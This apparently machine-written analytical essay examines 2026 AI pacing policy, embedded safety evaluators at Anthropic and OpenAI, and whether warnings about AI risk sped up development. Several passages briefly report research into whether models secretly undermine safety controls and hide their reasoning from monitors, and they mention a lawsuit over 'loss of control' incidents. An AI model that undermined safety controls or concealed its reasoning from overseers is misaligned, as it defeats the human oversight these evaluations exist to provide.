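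None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, which was the main purpose of Amodei's plan. They also don't require an evaluator to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. There is moderate evidence that his essay influenced the accord, but only on the outside evaluators. Zuckerberg, who had resisted a general slowdown, called the accord a "significant positive step".

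The accord says it might later make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", which CNBC took to mean that he would let them regulate themselves.

### Talks with China

Amodei's third step also seemed to make some progress that month. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

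The evidence that either 2026 text led to the announced dialogue is weak. Governments do not usually arrange a state visit in 13 days, and the summer's incidents had given both governments a practical reason to want a way to contact each other. The employees' letter is a slightly more plausible influence, because its signatories had asked for international work two months earlier. But Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Those officials could therefore have heard the argument from Altman rather than from the letter.

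### How the companies kept their promise

Anthropic started first, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic was to fund Accenture's work directly. The evaluators' letter had warned against just this sort of commercial tie.

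METR was a more convincing choice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cited Amodei's essay and the White House accord as commitments behind this work.

OpenAI narrowed its promise. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

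OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations. One was Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team would investigate whether training had given models a reason to undermine safety controls, whether tests could provoke the models to do so, and whether they had done so during internal use. It would also check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

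These are serious investigations, but the evaluators have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

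Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI was letting credible evaluators in at all, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

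He also noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the sentence in which OpenAI made that link. The accord commits companies to less than the pledge does, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer it as the standard. OpenAI was also under legal pressure, since California sued it that week over what the state called 80 incidents of "loss of control". The evidence that Amodei's essay led to the programme is therefore only moderate, though the evidence that it led to the pledge is strong.

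### The six-week delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment first. He said no safety incident had caused the delay.

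Anthropic was also trying out a 14-day waiting period. During the 14 days after it finished training a model that advanced the frontier, its researchers could use that model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gave people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one. He wanted Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

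He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. A national law could shrink the American lead over China in the same way. Amodei thought American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation by the full 90 days, and Chinese companies did not wait, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

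Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could confirm the new one. Anthropic alone would decide when its security was good enough, and where capabilities research ended and safety research began. It had also kept selling new products and released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace.

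But the same critic found the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. The prospectus also shows that Amodei had decided on the delay at least five weeks before he wrote about it, so Part 2 announced the delay but did not cause it. The September essay is harder to rule out as a cause, since a chief executive who had publicly asked everyone to slow down would be embarrassed if his own company did not.

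A few hours after Part 2 came out, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei thought voluntary measures were not enough and wrote that only a law could ensure that companies complied widely.

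### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Part 2. Many people suspected that its chief executive's warnings were meant as advertising or to hold back competitors. Albergotti (2026) had suggested a commercial motive in September in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, arguing that spending billions on a race for the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

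Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that the incumbents would write the rules and then "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would regulate it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) went further and predicted that regulation would rely on safety organizations with ties to Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement.

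Some commentators defended Amodei. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha wrote of hearing the same suspicion after the January essay, but thought Amodei felt a genuine obligation to describe what he saw coming. Amodei's record partly supports this. He co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before he had a company to protect. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the delay had probably erased a significant part of the company's several-month lead, though only Anthropic can know how large that lead was.

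Amodei could sincerely believe his warning and still propose rules that suit his company, so his sincerity does not answer Le Pogam's criticism. His rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic and any startup about to catch up with it, but not most startups. The charge about friendly evaluators is easier to test, and Anthropic gave its critics some support by choosing a business partner as its first evaluator.

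## Whether the warnings sped up AI development

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning people about the technology. According to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reprinted the post, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

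### What Altman knew

Altman had first-hand knowledge of only part of this. He proposed OpenAI to Musk by email in May 2015, so he should know whose ideas had influenced him. One of his blog posts that spring drew on the AI-in-a-box experiments associated with Yudkowsky, but the email did not mention Yudkowsky.

He took no part in DeepMind's fundraising in 2010, so he must have heard about it from others. A New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also report that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. All these accounts may come from the same few people.

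Altman also had something to gain from the post. Yudkowsky was a prominent critic of companies like Altman's, and it would be awkward for him to hear that he had helped start what he opposed. Altman even suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an article reposted on a blog, raised the possibility that Altman was trolling. But Altman gave up some of the credit himself by calling Yudkowsky's role critical. The two men were also at least on speaking terms, since Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes that same month, according to TIME (2023).

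There is moderate evidence that Yudkowsky's writing influenced the decision to found OpenAI, but only weak evidence that Altman would not have founded it otherwise.

Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had made people "interested" in AGI, which is different from making them afraid of it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met Yudkowsky when he was young, told the Times that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person smart enough to build it. Readers could learn from Yudkowsky that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, and ignore his warnings. Any acceleration therefore came partly from the promise of AI rather than the warnings. The two are hard to separate, because anyone who says a machine could kill everybody is also saying that it would be extraordinarily powerful.

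### Yudkowsky's own view

Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's founding was a disaster. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, he said he cried alone late at night afterwards and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." By 2021 he had written that the launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought it mattered more than everything else the people involved had done in their lives.

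If both men are right, Yudkowsky's writing helped cause what he considers one of the worst events in the history of AI. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, passed on a similar view from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought effective altruists' concern about AI had sped up progress by helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he thought the effective altruism community had not grappled with the question much. His remark is more credible because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, which gave him a reason to avoid the subject.

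### Four ways to speed up AI

A warning might speed up AI development by drawing investors' attention, attracting talented people, leading worried readers to found rival laboratories, or making governments afraid of falling behind.

For investors, the best evidence is Thiel's funding of DeepMind. McDowell (2026) reports Hassabis's recollection that venture capitalists were "quite confused" in 2010 when he pitched the company's plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Thiel already knew such ideas from the Singularity Summit, which he funded. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) describes superintelligence as a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Larry Page and the rationalist movement made it mainstream. That account gives too little credit to the systems that later worked, although DeepMind had none to show in 2010.

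The best evidence on talent comes from the Times profile. Its reporter routinely meets employees of leading AI companies who tell him, "somewhat sheepishly", that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began this fan fiction in 2010 to introduce more people to his ideas about reasoning. The employees' embarrassment makes them more believable, but the reporter does not say how many such employees he has met, or whether they make AI more capable or try to make it safe.

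Recruiting someone does not always add to the field's talent, either. Altman has said that he "stalked" Ilya Sutskever to persuade him to join OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), but Sutskever was already a leading researcher at Google. Musk has said that recruiting Sutskever was the key moment in the end of his own friendship with Page (Fortune, 2023). The move sped up AI only if Sutskever achieved more at OpenAI than he would have at Google.

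The best single document on rival laboratories is still Musk's email of November 2015, in which he linked his work for OpenAI to his fear of AI. The pattern has continued. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after he left OpenAI, and TIME counted it as at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders thought they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their competitors. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) describes how, by July, he was competing with Altman to build superintelligence. Both men agreed that AI could wipe out humanity.

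TIME observed that the race had only accelerated with each new company. This doesn't prove that the new companies caused the acceleration, because rapid progress also attracts new companies.

The evidence about governments is the weakest. Shane Legg predicted in 2011 that they might panic, but no public record connects a warning to the clearest example, the US commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI. An indirect effect is more plausible. If risk writing helped to create OpenAI, and ChatGPT frightened governments, the writing contributed to their fear even if no official read it. A commenter on a forum post by Akash reported that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had told a Communist Party conference that China needed to go all in to beat the United States to AGI, though this is one person's account of one speech. The commenter thought ChatGPT had given China a compelling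 reason to invest in AI, and concluded that the AI safety community had created the race.

### The essay that launched a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning about AI, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024 and launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time. According to Fortune, its first backers were the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

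Some of these people knew of Aschenbrenner before the essay. Friedman reportedly read one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021. But Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge-fund investor who put his own money into the fund and now advises it, said he had found the essay "provocative", which is moderate evidence that it helped to raise money. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 paper on AI races, as director of research.

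The fund buys shares in companies that should profit from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and bets against industries that might fall behind. When an investor asked why he had not backed startups instead, Aschenbrenner said AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it. In 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and it gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth invested in it.

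Many of his former allies disapproved. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI, but for the most part it wasn't. When a fund buys Intel shares on the stock market, the money goes to the investor who sold them, not to Intel. Early in 2025 the fund also disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options, which give the holder a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Such filings list the value of the shares covered rather than the price of the options, so the fund probably paid much less, and that money went to other investors.

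Buying shares can still help a company by pushing up their price, which lets the company raise more money when it issues new shares or uses them to pay staff. A $1.5 billion fund can hardly move the share price of a giant such as Broadcom, but it might matter to a smaller firm such as Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner whose shares it also held. Even if the whole fund had gone into building data centres, it would have been 0.3% of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate.

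Aschenbrenner may have had more effect on other investors' decisions. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many investors panicked and sold AI shares, while Aschenbrenner and Shulman bought them. A major technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." The market would very probably have recovered without him, but the story suggests that the essay and his own fund had given him some authority.

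Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, was more worried about Washington. He told Fortune that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them.

### The case against a large effect

Much of the progress behind modern AI did not depend on anyone's beliefs about superintelligence. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained it in about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

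Large companies understood what this meant without philosophers explaining it. Google had already started its Brain project in 2011, and in March 2013 it hired all three researchers. Facebook set up an AI laboratory that December under Yann LeCun, whom The Critic lists among those who doubt that AGI is near. Both companies could use better image recognition and translation in products they already sold.

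Computing was also getting cheaper. Suppose the price of a given amount of computation halves every two and a half years. An experiment that costs $40 million today, and that only someone who believes in AGI would pay for, will cost $10 million in five years, when an ordinary research manager might approve it. Falling prices therefore limit how long the field could have waited for someone to try such an experiment.

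### The case that the laboratories mattered

AI development depends on people willing to spend a lot of money early, as well as on cheap hardware and promising methods. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI then built larger and larger versions, up to GPT-3 in 2020, partly because its leaders thought greater scale might lead to AGI. A company that only wanted a better search engine had less reason to spend millions of dollars on a program that could write passable essays.

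OpenAI also changed how soon companies released their models. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that all of Altman's competitors had adopted his view that the public should get AI quickly, so that society could benefit from it and adapt to it.

Hassabis has estimated that Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, according to an interview transcript on Versolexis. He runs Google's AI work, so he is not a neutral source. Even if he is right, people on either side of the debate over whether the warnings sped up AI could cite his estimate. Google would have had Brain and Google Research even if nobody had written about AI risk, but it might not have had DeepMind to buy.

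In an October 2022 email, which Willison quotes on his blog, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor called Stability did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Competition could therefore make OpenAI publish sooner, but an estimate of how far OpenAI advanced the field should subtract any work that other groups gave up or never started because of OpenAI.

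### A rough estimate

A simple formula shows what people disagree about when they argue over the size of the effect:

expected acceleration = p × m

Here p is the probability that a laboratory would not have been founded without the writing, and m is the number of months by which that laboratory advanced the field. If p is 25% and m is 12, the expected acceleration is three months. This is the average of a 25% chance that the writing brought AI forward by a year and a 75% chance that it had no effect.

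The inputs in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them. The results are in months.

| Probability that the writing was necessary | Laboratory advanced AI by 3 months | By 12 months | By 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |

The largest result is 60 times the smallest, although none of the inputs is absurd.

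The right row depends on how much of the writing one assumes was never published. If Bostrom had never published *Superintelligence*, Musk would still have heard about the danger from Hassabis, and Altman could have heard about it from the people who read his drafts, so 10% seems reasonable for that one book. If nobody had written anything about AI risk since 2000, many of those conversations would not have happened, and 50% is easier to defend.

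Which column is right depends on what the founders and their staff would have done instead. Three months makes sense if Sutskever would have run much the same experiments at Google, and thirty-six months if nobody else would have paid for something like GPT-3 until computing was much cheaper.

The formula is also correct only if nobody would ever have founded the laboratory without the writing. If Altman would have started OpenAI anyway a year later, the writing brought AI forward by about a year at most, however important OpenAI became.

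Adding up several laboratories is harder, because one can be the reason for another. Musk testified that he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, DeepMind's owner, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the writing was necessary for DeepMind and, if DeepMind existed anyway, a 40% chance that it was necessary for OpenAI. If nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind to compete with, the writing's total chance of being necessary for OpenAI was:

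0.3 + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.58

If OpenAI advanced the field by 12 months, this raises its part of the estimate from 4.8 months to about 7.

People in the rationalist community have guessed that the warnings sped up AI development by anywhere from several months to more than a decade. A decade is very hard to justify because, with p at 50%, the laboratory would have had to advance the field by 20 years, which is longer than the time from DeepMind's founding to 2026. No speedup at all is also hard to believe, given how few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010. It seems most plausible that all the writing together sped up development by between a month or two and a year, but this is a judgment that the arithmetic cannot confirm.

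### The safety teams

Founders who accept that they sped up AI can still argue that, if AGI was coming anyway, it may be better that people who feared it built the leading laboratories. Other founders might not have hired safety researchers or given anyone the power to stop a release. Some members of the rationalist community make this argument. They had expected AGI to come from finance or an ordinary technology company, and consider DeepMind and OpenAI an improvement.

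Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has a four-person safety panel, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. OpenAI's founders had discussed a similar board in October 2015, before the company existed. In 2022, Anthropic kept its first Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it.

But any company with a product as widely used as ChatGPT might need a safety panel, whatever its founders had read. Kolter said the panel's work was "not just" about existential concerns, and its job also includes addressing chatbots' harm to people's mental health.

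OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment in 2023, but the team dissolved in May 2024 after its co-leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Axios described Sutskever as the last influential leader at OpenAI known to question Altman's push to deploy AI quickly.

Safety research itself can speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly as alignment research. OpenAI later used this approach, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to train ChatGPT. The training made the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but also far more useful and so easier to sell.

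Another defence of OpenAI is that ChatGPT let the public and politicians discuss AI risk with a real system in front of them. That is true, but if another company would have released a similar chatbot a year later, OpenAI brought the debate forward by only a year and sped up the technology by the same amount.

Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much time was lost and how much safety was gained. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. If the laboratories brought AI forward by three months, their safety work has to lower the risk by more than half a point to make up for the lost time. If they brought it forward by 18 months, the reduction has to be more than three points.

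The lost time may have mattered less than this suggests. Dario Amodei argues that researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of earlier years. If every stage of development happened a year earlier, researchers lost a year with those weak models but had just as long to study the strong ones.

Yudkowsky does not think the safety teams change the result. He told the Times that OpenAI's management was "noticeably worse than the pack" and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but added, "None of this makes a difference." Because he expects everyone to die whichever company builds superhuman AI first, he sees no safety gain to offset the lost time.
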